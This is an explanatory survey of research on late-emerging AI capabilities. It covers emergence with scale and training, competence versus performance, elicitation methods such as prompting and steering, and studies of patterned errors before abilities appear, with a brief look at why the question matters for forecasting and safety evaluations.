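# Whether late-emerging AI capabilities can be elicited without direct training

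## What it means for a capability to appear late and to be elicited

A late-emerging capability is an ability that ordinary tests detect only late in an AI model's main training, only in larger models, or only after a further stage of training. Three-digit addition and multi-step reasoning are standard examples in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, for instance by rewording the question or by a very small amount of extra training. Teaching means using training to give a model an ability it lacked. Researchers disagree about whether a late-emerging capability has been elicited or taught when it first shows up in tests. If the model had the ability all along, someone could have elicited it earlier.

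### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. After each batch of documents, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next tokens a little more probable. The average error of these predictions, called the pretraining loss, falls as the model improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

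All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are usually made by fine-tuning on worked reasoning and then using reinforcement learning with these automatic checks.

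During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Many release only the last one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all of theirs, which lets outsiders test one model at many points in its training. Their 32-billion-parameter model was trained first on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code ("midtraining"), and then on another 100 billion in a stage that taught it to handle long documents. All this took roughly 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, to prepare the model for post-training. A base model like this has therefore already been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, so an experiment that finds reasoning in it may be finding something the developer put there on purpose.

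Researchers usually test a base model with a few-shot prompt, which shows it several solved examples and then the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The weights were the same each time, so a score reflects the prompt as well as the model.

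### Three senses of "late"

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Here "late" means only at larger scale. Their first example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. They concluded that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data could lower it.

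"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives a cautionary example from a test called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

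The 2022 definition speaks of abilities that are "present" or "not present", but what Wei and colleagues plotted was mostly whether a few-shot prompt lifted the score above chance. An ability that a small model has, and that few-shot prompts fail to reach, counts as absent on those plots. (A separate dispute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, is whether the jumps come from the choice of metric.)

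"Late" can also mean late in a single training run, where researchers compare checkpoints of one model. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on coloured shapes, then asked them for a combination of size and colour missing from the training images. Ordinary prompts began to work after around 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked in others. Intervening on the model's internal state worked from about 6,000 steps in every run, and nothing the researchers tried worked before then.

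Lateness in scale and lateness in a training run are closely related. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, plotted task scores against pretraining loss and found that models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had similar scores at equal loss. A bigger model early in its training can therefore have the same loss and a similar score to a smaller one near the end. The point of emergence is the loss at which the score first rises above chance.

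Abilities that appear only after post-training do not fit on that axis, because they come from a change in the kind of training signal. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the abilities of reasoning models in a separate section. This kind of lateness has become more important because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

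### Having an ability and showing it

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. For example, a student may know the material but fail an exam out of nerves, or know nothing and pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction without the word "knowledge" so that it can apply to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

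A competent model can fail in several ways. The test may require a skill besides the one being measured. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model tracks grammar can ask it which of two numbered sentences is better English, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Asking requires the model to interpret an instruction and answer with a number, and it often gives worse results. The model may also lack room to compute, in which case letting it write out intermediate steps can turn failure into success with no change to the weights. Or one mechanism may interfere with another. In small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a general method can already be in place while memorised answers still spoil the output.

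Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared demanding and less demanding tests of analogy, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar. Scores on the two kinds of test differed most for models with fewer parameters and less training, much as young children fail a complicated version of a task but pass a simple one. Researchers look for early signs of a capability in these same models, so ordinary tests will tend to make it seem to appear later than it does.

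Not everybody accepts the distinction between competence and performance for machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that when they fail "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper answers that the probabilities a model assigns to strings can hold information that its prompted answers do not show. That seems right for grammar, where the probabilities are easy to read off. It is harder to decide what "ideal conditions" allow. If they allow a prompt that spells out the whole method, almost any model is competent at almost anything, so the distinction is useful only if there is some limit on the help.

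This limit matters most when the score is at chance. Suppose two models both score 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. One has learned nothing about the subject, while the other computes the right answer internally but has no reliable link from that answer to the letter it must print. More questions of the same kind would only make the 25% estimate more precise. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, where elicitation and teaching can start from identical scores and both can raise accuracy as the data grow. Telling the two models apart requires intervening and then working out how much the intervention supplied. If a slight intervention brings the ability out, the ability was latent, but a failed intervention doesn't show that the ability was absent, because a different one might have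 worked.

### From a changed prompt to full training

The available interventions form a rough ladder, ordered by how much they could add to the model.

The smallest interventions change only the prompt or the sampling. The researcher rewords the question, adds solved examples, asks for intermediate steps, or draws many answers and looks for a correct one. The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average looks incapable when given one try, but has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 99%, so pass@k is evidence of capability only when guessing is unlikely to produce a correct answer within k tries.

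Steering is the next level up. It adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The vector typically represents a direction that the network already uses, such as the one for "blue" in the experiment with coloured shapes. The level above steering is training with only a few examples or only a few trainable parameters. LoRA, a common way to limit the parameters, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The top level is full training on the task itself.

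Every method below the top rung can count as light elicitation, provided that it carries too little information to contain the skill. This condition matters more than the order of the rungs, because a long prompt that includes the grammar of an invented language could teach a model something without changing any weights. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring, in bits, how much predictive structure training writes into a model's weights.

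Training is direct when it includes enough examples of the target task, or enough rewards for it, that the model could have learned the skill from them. People disagree about where that threshold lies. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned early checkpoints on the training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics word problems. This moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, and more data moved it further. The curves are compatible with two readings. Fine-tuning may have uncovered a skill that few-shot prompts had missed. The weakest checkpoints stayed near the floor after the same training, so the data alone did not suffice, which supports this reading. Alternatively, the training problems may have taught the method to models that were nearly ready for it, which would explain why more problems helped weaker models.

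Whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it may differ from task to task. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, researchers fine-tuned on one set of questions and tested on another. The training questions can teach the format, but they contain little of the history or law needed to answer the test questions, so elicitation is the more natural explanation. Arithmetic reasoning problems share a method, which a model could learn from the training examples.

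### What later training might be doing

Some researchers hold that later training mostly brings out capabilities a model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) argues that base models have already learned strong capabilities and that post-training does not add much. Part of its evidence is earlier work that found that base and post-trained models choose nearly the same tokens, and that most of the differences are stylistic. That evidence is better for chat than for long reasoning, where a few different tokens can change everything that follows.

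Others think later training often creates abilities. Reinforcement learning in particular has a reputation for discovering new ones, and Ettinger and colleagues claim that their preference training expands the model's reasoning frontier beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone provides.

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the name of a training method doesn't determine whether it elicits a capability or creates one. They ask whether the behaviour was already within the base model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce under a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Making behaviours in that set more probable is elicitation, and enlarging the set is creation. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could enlarge the set, while reinforcement learning might not.

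Their reason lies in the mathematics of a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises distance from the base model. If p₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Suppose a correct answer is a thousand times rarer than a wrong one, correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. The exponential term multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 22,000, so after training the correct answer is about 22 times more common. The benchmark score rises sharply, although the model could already produce every answer it now gives. But the formula describes an ideal endpoint, and real training can only reward a correct answer that has been sampled. Which answers are within reach therefore depends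 on the sampling budget, since ten thousand samples can include rarer answers than ten, and Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique measure.

On an intermediate view, the outcome depends on which component skills the model has. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right half the time completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Training that makes each step reliable will seem to create a new ability, even though the model could already do every step some of the time. If the model can't do one of the steps at all, training that only reweights its existing skills won't supply it. Whether the overall skill counts as elicited or taught depends partly on whether the model had to learn to combine the steps.

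### Why forecasters and safety testers care

Snell and colleagues knew of no established way to predict when, or whether, a later model would succeed at a task on which every existing model scores at chance. Policymakers want advance warning of abilities such as deception or help with biological weapons. If such abilities are latent in models before they appear, eliciting them from current models could show what later models will do when simply asked. But if developers have to teach models these abilities, forecasters should watch training data and methods instead.

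In safety testing, it matters whether an ability is latent or has to be taught. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, whereas having to teach a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that differences in elicitation mattered more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to know that they have elicited its best performance.

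*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a practical standard that testers should enhance a model about as much as a motivated bad actor would. It notes that there is always some further way to improve a score, and leaves open how much effort is enough. The standard is hardest to apply to models whose weights are public. Developers cannot recall these models, so people could use elicitation methods invented later to bring out an ability that testers missed.

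## What models produce before a capability works

A model that fails a test often gives wrong answers that follow a pattern. It may copy a nearby example, give whichever answer is most common, or solve a simpler problem than the one in the prompt. As training continues, one kind of error can replace another while the score stays at or below chance. Researchers could use such changes to predict that a capability will emerge, but it is less clear that the changes are evidence of an ability someone could already elicit.

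### From copying an example to combining definitions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which two ways of using a prompt lead to different answers. Each prompt sets up a tiny invented language. In one example, "small" adds the ending -il to a made-up word, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows these rules through solved lines such as "small dap = dap-il". It also shows three of the four possible combinations of size and number, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then asks for the fourth, "big many wug".

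A model that combines the two definitions answers wug-or-nak, while one that copies the closest example, the other line containing "big", answers wug-or-um. The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answers during pretraining.

The researchers scored the models in two main ways. In the four-choice test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the four possible forms; guessing would be right 25% of the time. In exact generation, the model had to write the form itself.

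They also wanted to know which part of the prompt was driving the answer. Language models draw on earlier words through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers blocked it for chosen words at the point where the model produces its answer. They blocked the -um in the closest example, and separately the word "many" in the question (the "requested value"). Each time they measured how the balance between the two candidates shifted. If m is the log-probability of the correct form minus that of the copied form, the measure of control is

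D = |change in m from blocking the closest ending| − |change in m from blocking the requested value|

When D is positive, the closest example has more influence on the answer. When D is negative, the requested value has more.

The fullest series of checkpoints came from OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the research institute Ai2. Its behaviours appeared in this order:

| Behaviour of OLMo-2-7B | Tokens of pretraining |
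|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the requested made-up word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for a single word of the first kind ("big", "small") | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt already shows | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for a single word of the second kind ("one", "many") | 338 billion |
| Requested value overtakes the closest example | between 336 and 630 billion |
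| Four-choice accuracy on the missing combination rises above chance | 1.5 trillion (1.8 trillion on new prompts) |
| Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

At 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied forms were about equally probable, and four-choice accuracy was still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The low score reflects a consistent bias towards wrong forms, so it is more informative than a score of exactly 25% would be.

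The last row marks only the start of exact generation, because 3.6 trillion tokens is where a fitted curve crosses 15%. At the final checkpoint of the main pretraining stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts but wrote it on only 17%. The released version, after more training on selected data, ranked it first on 69% and wrote it on 30%.

The failures also differ between models. Pythia-12B, an older open model, wrote the copied form on 47% of prompts and the correct one on 3%. The released OLMo-2-7B wrote the copied form on 4%, and its usual error was a word with one ending instead of two (63%). These are two finished models rather than two stages of one, but an accuracy score would count both kinds of error simply as failures.

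Model size doesn't explain which models copy. Of the 17 finished models that Yang and colleagues compared, six mostly favoured the copied form, eight mostly favoured the correct one and three were in between. Pythia-12B mostly favoured the copied form, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh of the parameters, combined the definitions.

### Training runs that departed from this order

The same researchers followed 17 training runs through their saved checkpoints. Seven ended above chance on the four-choice test. Two of those seven, OLMo-3-7B and Comma-v0.1-1T, met every criterion for showing the same order as OLMo-2-7B. Comma is the better confirmation because Ai2 developed both OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.

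The other four models fit the pattern less clearly. In OLMo-2-13B, the requested value took control early, lost it at 630 billion tokens and regained it by 839 billion. In SmolLM3-3B, control shifted before accuracy rose, but the influence of the closest example later grew back. Marin-8B had already passed both points at its first public checkpoint, so the order is unknown. OLMo-7B-0424, an older Ai2 model, is the real exception, because its fitted accuracy passed chance at 1.6 trillion tokens while its D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion.

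Ten runs never got above chance, and the requested value did not gain lasting control in any of them. A lasting shift in control is therefore a fairly good marker of later success, but a momentary shift is weak evidence. For example, OpenLLaMA-7B-v2's D dipped just below zero at its last checkpoint, but the model had no success on the test.

The order also changed in a second version of the task, which replaced the made-up words and their endings with short codes and symbols. OLMo-2-7B reached the 15% mark for writing the missing combination at 131 billion tokens and passed chance on the four-choice test at about 143 billion. Control shifted by 168 billion, too close to the rise in accuracy to separate the two. The ability to write combinations already shown in the prompt came much later, at 815 billion.

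The tenfold gap between the two versions matters more for dating a capability than their order. Both require the model to combine two definitions from the prompt, but it began to succeed after about 140 billion tokens with codes and about 1.5 trillion with word endings. The coded version may be easier because the model does not have to reproduce an unfamiliar word. Still, a tester who used only the invented words would have concluded that the model could not combine definitions when it could already do so with codes. Finished models showed a comparable result in Southern Quechua, a real language with similar endings. Qwen3-8B almost always ranked the correct form first when the researchers split the endings into separate tokens, but did so on only 42% of prompts in ordinary spelling.

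Training directly on the task also removed the order. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on the task, accuracy passed chance within 10 or 20 steps and 90% by step 50, after about 1,600 examples. Control shifted at step 20, no earlier than accuracy. The slow sequence is therefore a property of ordinary pretraining, and a model can learn the task without following that sequence.

### Facts arrive after a plateau, and so do confident errors

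Wrong answers also change in stages when a model learns facts, which doesn't require combining definitions. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 44 million parameters by default, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current location. The test used new wordings about the same people, so the models could not answer by repeating memorised sentences.

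The models first learned which answers were common. If 100 cities are equally common birthplaces, a model at this stage gives each city a probability of 1%, whoever the biography is about. Its error is then ln 100, or about 4.6, the lowest possible without knowledge of individuals. The models' error stayed at this minimum for a long time, almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, before they began to link people to their own details.

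During the plateau, the model's attention to names grew while its score stood still. A model has to attend to the name to predict where someone was born. To test whether this attention helped learning, the researchers restarted training from scratch and supplied the new model with attention patterns from an earlier model's checkpoints. Patterns from late in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it eliminated the plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps made learning slower than untrained patterns did. At that point, the earlier model attended to words that indicate the type of detail, such as "born in", which helps predict common answers but not the answer for a particular person.

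So a flat score can hide real progress. During the plateau, the models developed mechanisms for storing and finding facts, but Zucchet and colleagues conclude that data seen before the plateau ends does not stay in the final model. If they are right, a prompt cannot elicit people's birthplaces from a model on the plateau, even if it fluently names a city, because the model has not stored them. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data much more often than others. Training first on a small group and then on everybody increased the total knowledge the models stored.

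The study found that the models started hallucinating when they started learning facts about individual people. Before then, they spread their probability over all the plausible cities, which is the right response to an unfamiliar name. Afterwards, they also gave confident wrong answers about people they had never seen, though they were less confident than about people they knew. Because this kind of error appears with the capability, a tester who looked only at unfamiliar names would see the model get worse just as it started to learn.

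Fine-tuning on facts about new people damaged the models' knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people from the original data did not cause this damage. The experiments used small models and artificial text, and the researchers speculate that separate skills in large language models go through similar plateaus.

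### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, gave awards to eleven. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested Google's PaLM models on all eleven. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores followed a U-shaped curve on six tasks, falling and then rising. They kept falling on four tasks and improved throughout on the other, a test of repetitive algebra.

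Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains a "distractor task", an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One prompt asks for the first digit of "998+109", treated as text and not computed. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1,107 and answers 1. On this view, small models can do neither task and score around chance, medium-sized models learn the distractor task and score lower, and large models learn to ignore it. A falling score can therefore mean that a model is becoming more capable. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally.

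The upturn was often modest. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters. On a test of negated questions, even the best model scored close to chance.

Adding one solved example to the prompt improved the largest PaLM model on all four tasks where performance had kept getting worse with scale. Three of the scaling curves became U-shaped, and the other flattened. One randomly chosen example can show what kind of answer is expected, but it can hardly teach the skill, so some of the largest model's errors must have come from doing the wrong task rather than from being unable to do the right one.

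Opposite trends on easy and hard questions can also cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam into ten groups by difficulty and examined 56 models' scores. As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell, and then rose steadily.

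A hypothetical test, with half its questions easy and half hard, shows how this can produce a jump. The smallest model scores 25% on both halves. A larger one scores 35% on the easy half and 15% on the hard half, and a still larger one scores 30% and 20%. All three average 25%, so a plot of the average is flat. If the next model scores 45% and 30%, the average jumps to 37.5%. Wu and Lo found that overall scores began to rise sharply at roughly the point where scores on the easy questions began to rise for the second time.

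For the hard questions, the paper borrows the explanation that a distractor misleads smaller models. One question asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", and smaller models gave it an average probability of 18%, less than any other option. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "not" in it. It is reasonable to think the models missed the "not", but that doesn't explain why another wrong option, "cold to hot ever", also got 29%.

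The method of sorting the questions raises a further difficulty. A question counted as hard if models below the jump did badly on it, so "hard" partly means "misleading to small models". This definition accounts for the low scores in that group, but not for the direction of the trends, which the explanation relies on.

### Whether the jump comes from the metric

Another explanation is that the scoring method makes improvement look sudden, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). As Snell and colleagues summarise it, emergence typically appears under all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. A continuous metric, such as the probability of the correct answer, should show smooth improvement across the same models.

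If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, as in any task with ten independent steps. That is about 0.1% when p is 50%, 11% when it is 80% and 60% when it is 95%. Raising per-token accuracy by 30 points, from 50% to 80%, adds about 11 points to the exact-match score, but raising it another 15 points, to 95%, adds about 49. A plot of exact match would therefore show a sudden jump even though per-token accuracy rose gradually.

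If this is what happens, a late-emerging capability existed earlier in a less reliable form. This could explain part of the long delay in OLMo-2-7B between choosing the right word and writing it, because writing it requires getting the made-up word and both endings right at once.

Snell and colleagues reply that for many purposes people care about an all-or-nothing outcome. Policymakers who worry about malicious software, for example, will want to know whether it runs. Snell and colleagues also scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by the probability of the correct answer, and still found the jump.

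Wu and Lo also used a continuous score, derived from the probability that a model gives to the correct option. The curve for a test on Persian became smooth, but MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions still showed a sharp rise, so the choice of metric explains only some jumps. Even a jump that remains with a continuous score doesn't necessarily mean that models suddenly acquired a capability, because it may come from averaging over questions whose scores move in opposite directions.

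### The same training with different luck

Researchers usually plot one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add longer ones. At many sizes, some runs did well, others failed, and few fell in between.

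A plot of performance against model size can show a smooth climb or a sudden jump on the same task, depending on the random seed. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, and the chance of success then rose gradually with size. The most common result stayed low until a larger size, then rose sharply. Someone who trained one model per size would probably conclude that the ability first appears at that larger size, although smaller models sometimes learned it. The runs still fell into two clusters when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error, so the choice of metric did not create the clusters.

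Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They made 80 versions this way and trained each on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most versions scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Beyond 20%, they all scored around chance or better. The versions near zero were not producing valid answer choices, so the results are stronger evidence about learning the answer format, which can come before the skill, than about knowledge of the subjects.

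Their grammar experiment gives a clearer example of a wrong answer. Models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and a wrong rule based only on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they had thoroughly learned the wrong rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and followed no consistent rule.

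One failed training run doesn't show that models of that size can't learn a skill, though the model that failed may truly lack it. Zhao and colleagues take the strong view that each model either firmly knows or does not know the concept in question. They also found that average accuracy on a counting task fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. PaLM has only one run at each size, so chance differences between runs may also have shaped some of its U-shaped curves.

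### Early errors that stay

Patterned errors do not always give way to right answers. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words, a small corpus meant to be closer to what a child hears. They tracked its progress with BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical categories. Each category has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one.

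In 34 categories, the model tended to be right early in training and stayed that way. In nine, it started out wrong and later became right. In 24, it tended to be wrong early on and the researchers classified it as staying wrong, although it became right in one of these near the end. No category went from right to wrong, and most of the sorting had happened by about step 7,000 of 30,800.

Early in training, a model relies heavily on which word tends to follow which. Manna and colleagues suspect that this is why it gets stuck preferring some bad sentences. For example, the test pairs the good sentence "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the bad one "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" roughly 649 times as often as "irritating" does. It becomes clear that "about" doesn't work only at the end of the sentence, and they think this later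 signal is too weak to correct the model's preference.

So far, this idea has been checked only by eye. The researchers considered 14 of the 24 categories classified as wrong suitable for checking, and word pairs favoured the wrong answer in 12 of those. They had not yet built a word-pair model to test the idea properly. Some of the test items are also poor. One compares "Robert has saluted" with the ungrammatical "Robert has gone to", but "gone to" is so common that a preference for it is weak evidence about grammar. The classification compares total perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model) across all the sentences in a category, so a few sentences with rare words could change the result.

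The model was also weak, scoring below all five of the study's comparisons, which included human results and a simple statistical model of five-word sequences. Longer training on more text might have corrected many of the errors that persisted. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that an early wrong preference is the start of a U-shaped curve, in which performance gets worse and then recovers.

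### Testing what lies behind a wrong answer

An early error can show that a model is using the relevant part of the prompt, but not by itself that the model can produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested these abilities separately by editing the model's internal state. They took the representation at the word that names the requested value, such as "many", and replaced it with the one from a prompt that asked for the alternative, "one". The results suggest that Pythia models used the requested value but generally could not produce a combination that was missing from the prompt. After the edit, they gave the new target answer on 59 to 69% of prompts when that combination already appeared in the prompt, but on at most 8% when it did not.

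To test whether a tendency to copy was hiding the right answer, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied form. Those heads almost stopped attending to the closest ending, but the model's exact-generation score stayed at zero.

A different intervention had a more mixed result. In an early checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the researchers disrupted 16 attention heads that specialise in copying sequences. When given the correct word up to the second ending, the model then chose that ending correctly 36% of the time, up from 2%. But when it had to write the whole word, its success rate rose only from 3% to 7%. Copying had been masking a latent part of the skill, but disrupting these heads did not reliably elicit the whole skill.

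Practice on the task did work. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B further, replacing 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then ask about them. After 50 million tokens, the model wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts, and later on nearly all. They conclude that training has to build the answer and that removing an obstacle is not enough. This fits their evidence, including their finding that larger models trained on similar documents improved at this task but not at other tests of combining rules. However, their result does not rule out that some other intervention would have worked. The documents had the same form as the test, so this was direct training, and the fast improvement could also mean that the models almost had the ability already.

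PaLM's errors on the inverse-scaling tasks were different, because one example in the prompt was enough to improve the largest model's scores. On these tasks and in the invented languages, models reached wrong answers by following an easier pattern. At least part of the right behaviour was available in PaLM, but most of it was not available in the small models. Researchers could not have distinguished the two cases from the outputs alone. The same uncertainty applies to image generators whose early pictures resemble a class from the training data instead of the requested combination, and to base models that give wrong reports about their own internal states. Early errors are still useful for choosing an intervention. Yang and colleagues chose which ten heads to penalise by measuring how much each one contributed to the copied answer.

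## Drawing out capabilities at earlier checkpoints without changing the weights

Researchers can look for a capability before it shows up in ordinary tests by prompting an earlier checkpoint differently or altering its internal activations while it runs. Because the weights stay fixed, the model can't learn anything lasting from the attempt. Park and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment of this kind on small image generators, where they controlled everything the model saw.

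### Learning to draw a small blue circle

The image generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. The training pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. A model that has learned colour and size as separate properties should be able to combine them.

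The prompt was a short list of numbers giving the circle's size and its amounts of red, green and blue. A separate classifier checked the colour and size of each circle the model generated.

How quickly the models learned a property depended on its concept signal, which is how much the picture changes when the property changes. If G is the process that turns a list of properties z into a picture, the concept signal of property i is

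σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

Switching from pure red to pure blue changes the pixels much more than switching between two shades of purple, so a model trained to reduce pixel errors gains more from learning the first distinction. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between the two colours or the difference between the two sizes, the models needed fewer training steps to get that property right in the unseen combination.

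The concept signal also determined what the early mistakes looked like. A model asked for a small blue circle at first drew something close to a small red one if size had the stronger signal, or a large blue one if colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, and it lasted longer when the signals were more unequal. It resembles the copying in the invented-language test, where models also got one property right and took the other from a familiar example.

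Park and colleagues plotted accuracy on colour against accuracy on size at each checkpoint. The path first headed towards the corner for the wrong training class, then turned sharply towards the corner for small blue circles. The ordinary loss and accuracy curves did not clearly show this turn. They also wrote equations that reproduce the path, but the equations assume that training pulls the model first towards the wrong class and later towards the right one, so they describe the turn without explaining why it happens.

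### Exaggerating the request

Park and colleagues suspected that by the time of the turn, a model had already separated colour from size and only lacked a reliable link from the prompt to those properties. They tested this with two interventions on checkpoints from five training runs.

The first intervention exaggerated the input. If the usual value for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers asked for stronger blues, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). They tried five levels and reported the best score.

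The second changed the conditioning vector h, the internal vector that the model computes from the prompt and uses to guide the drawing. The researchers added more of the component that stands for "blue" and subtracted some of the component that stands for "large":

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

The experiments used four values of α and four of β. Both interventions only amplify properties that appeared separately in the training data, and neither includes a picture of a small blue circle, so they count as light elicitation.

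Both interventions worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps, when the path turned. Ordinary prompts needed about 8,000 steps or never worked. Before the turn, neither intervention worked, and classifier-free guidance, a standard way of strengthening a prompt's influence on a picture, did not help either.

The failures before the turn suggest that the models acquired the capability during training, over a fairly short period. Park and colleagues hypothesise that such a capability arrives suddenly and at a consistent time, though it can take indefinitely long to appear under ordinary prompts. However, they tried only a few methods before the turn, all of which amplified the request in some way.

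Incomplete labels made the delay longer. People rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so an image generator asked for a yellow strawberry may draw a red one. To imitate this, the researchers trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and left the colour out of some of the prompts for red triangles. When half of those prompts lacked the colour, three of five runs still could not draw a blue triangle on request after 2,000 steps, whereas exaggerated prompts worked from about 1,000 steps.

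### Faces and a borrowed input module

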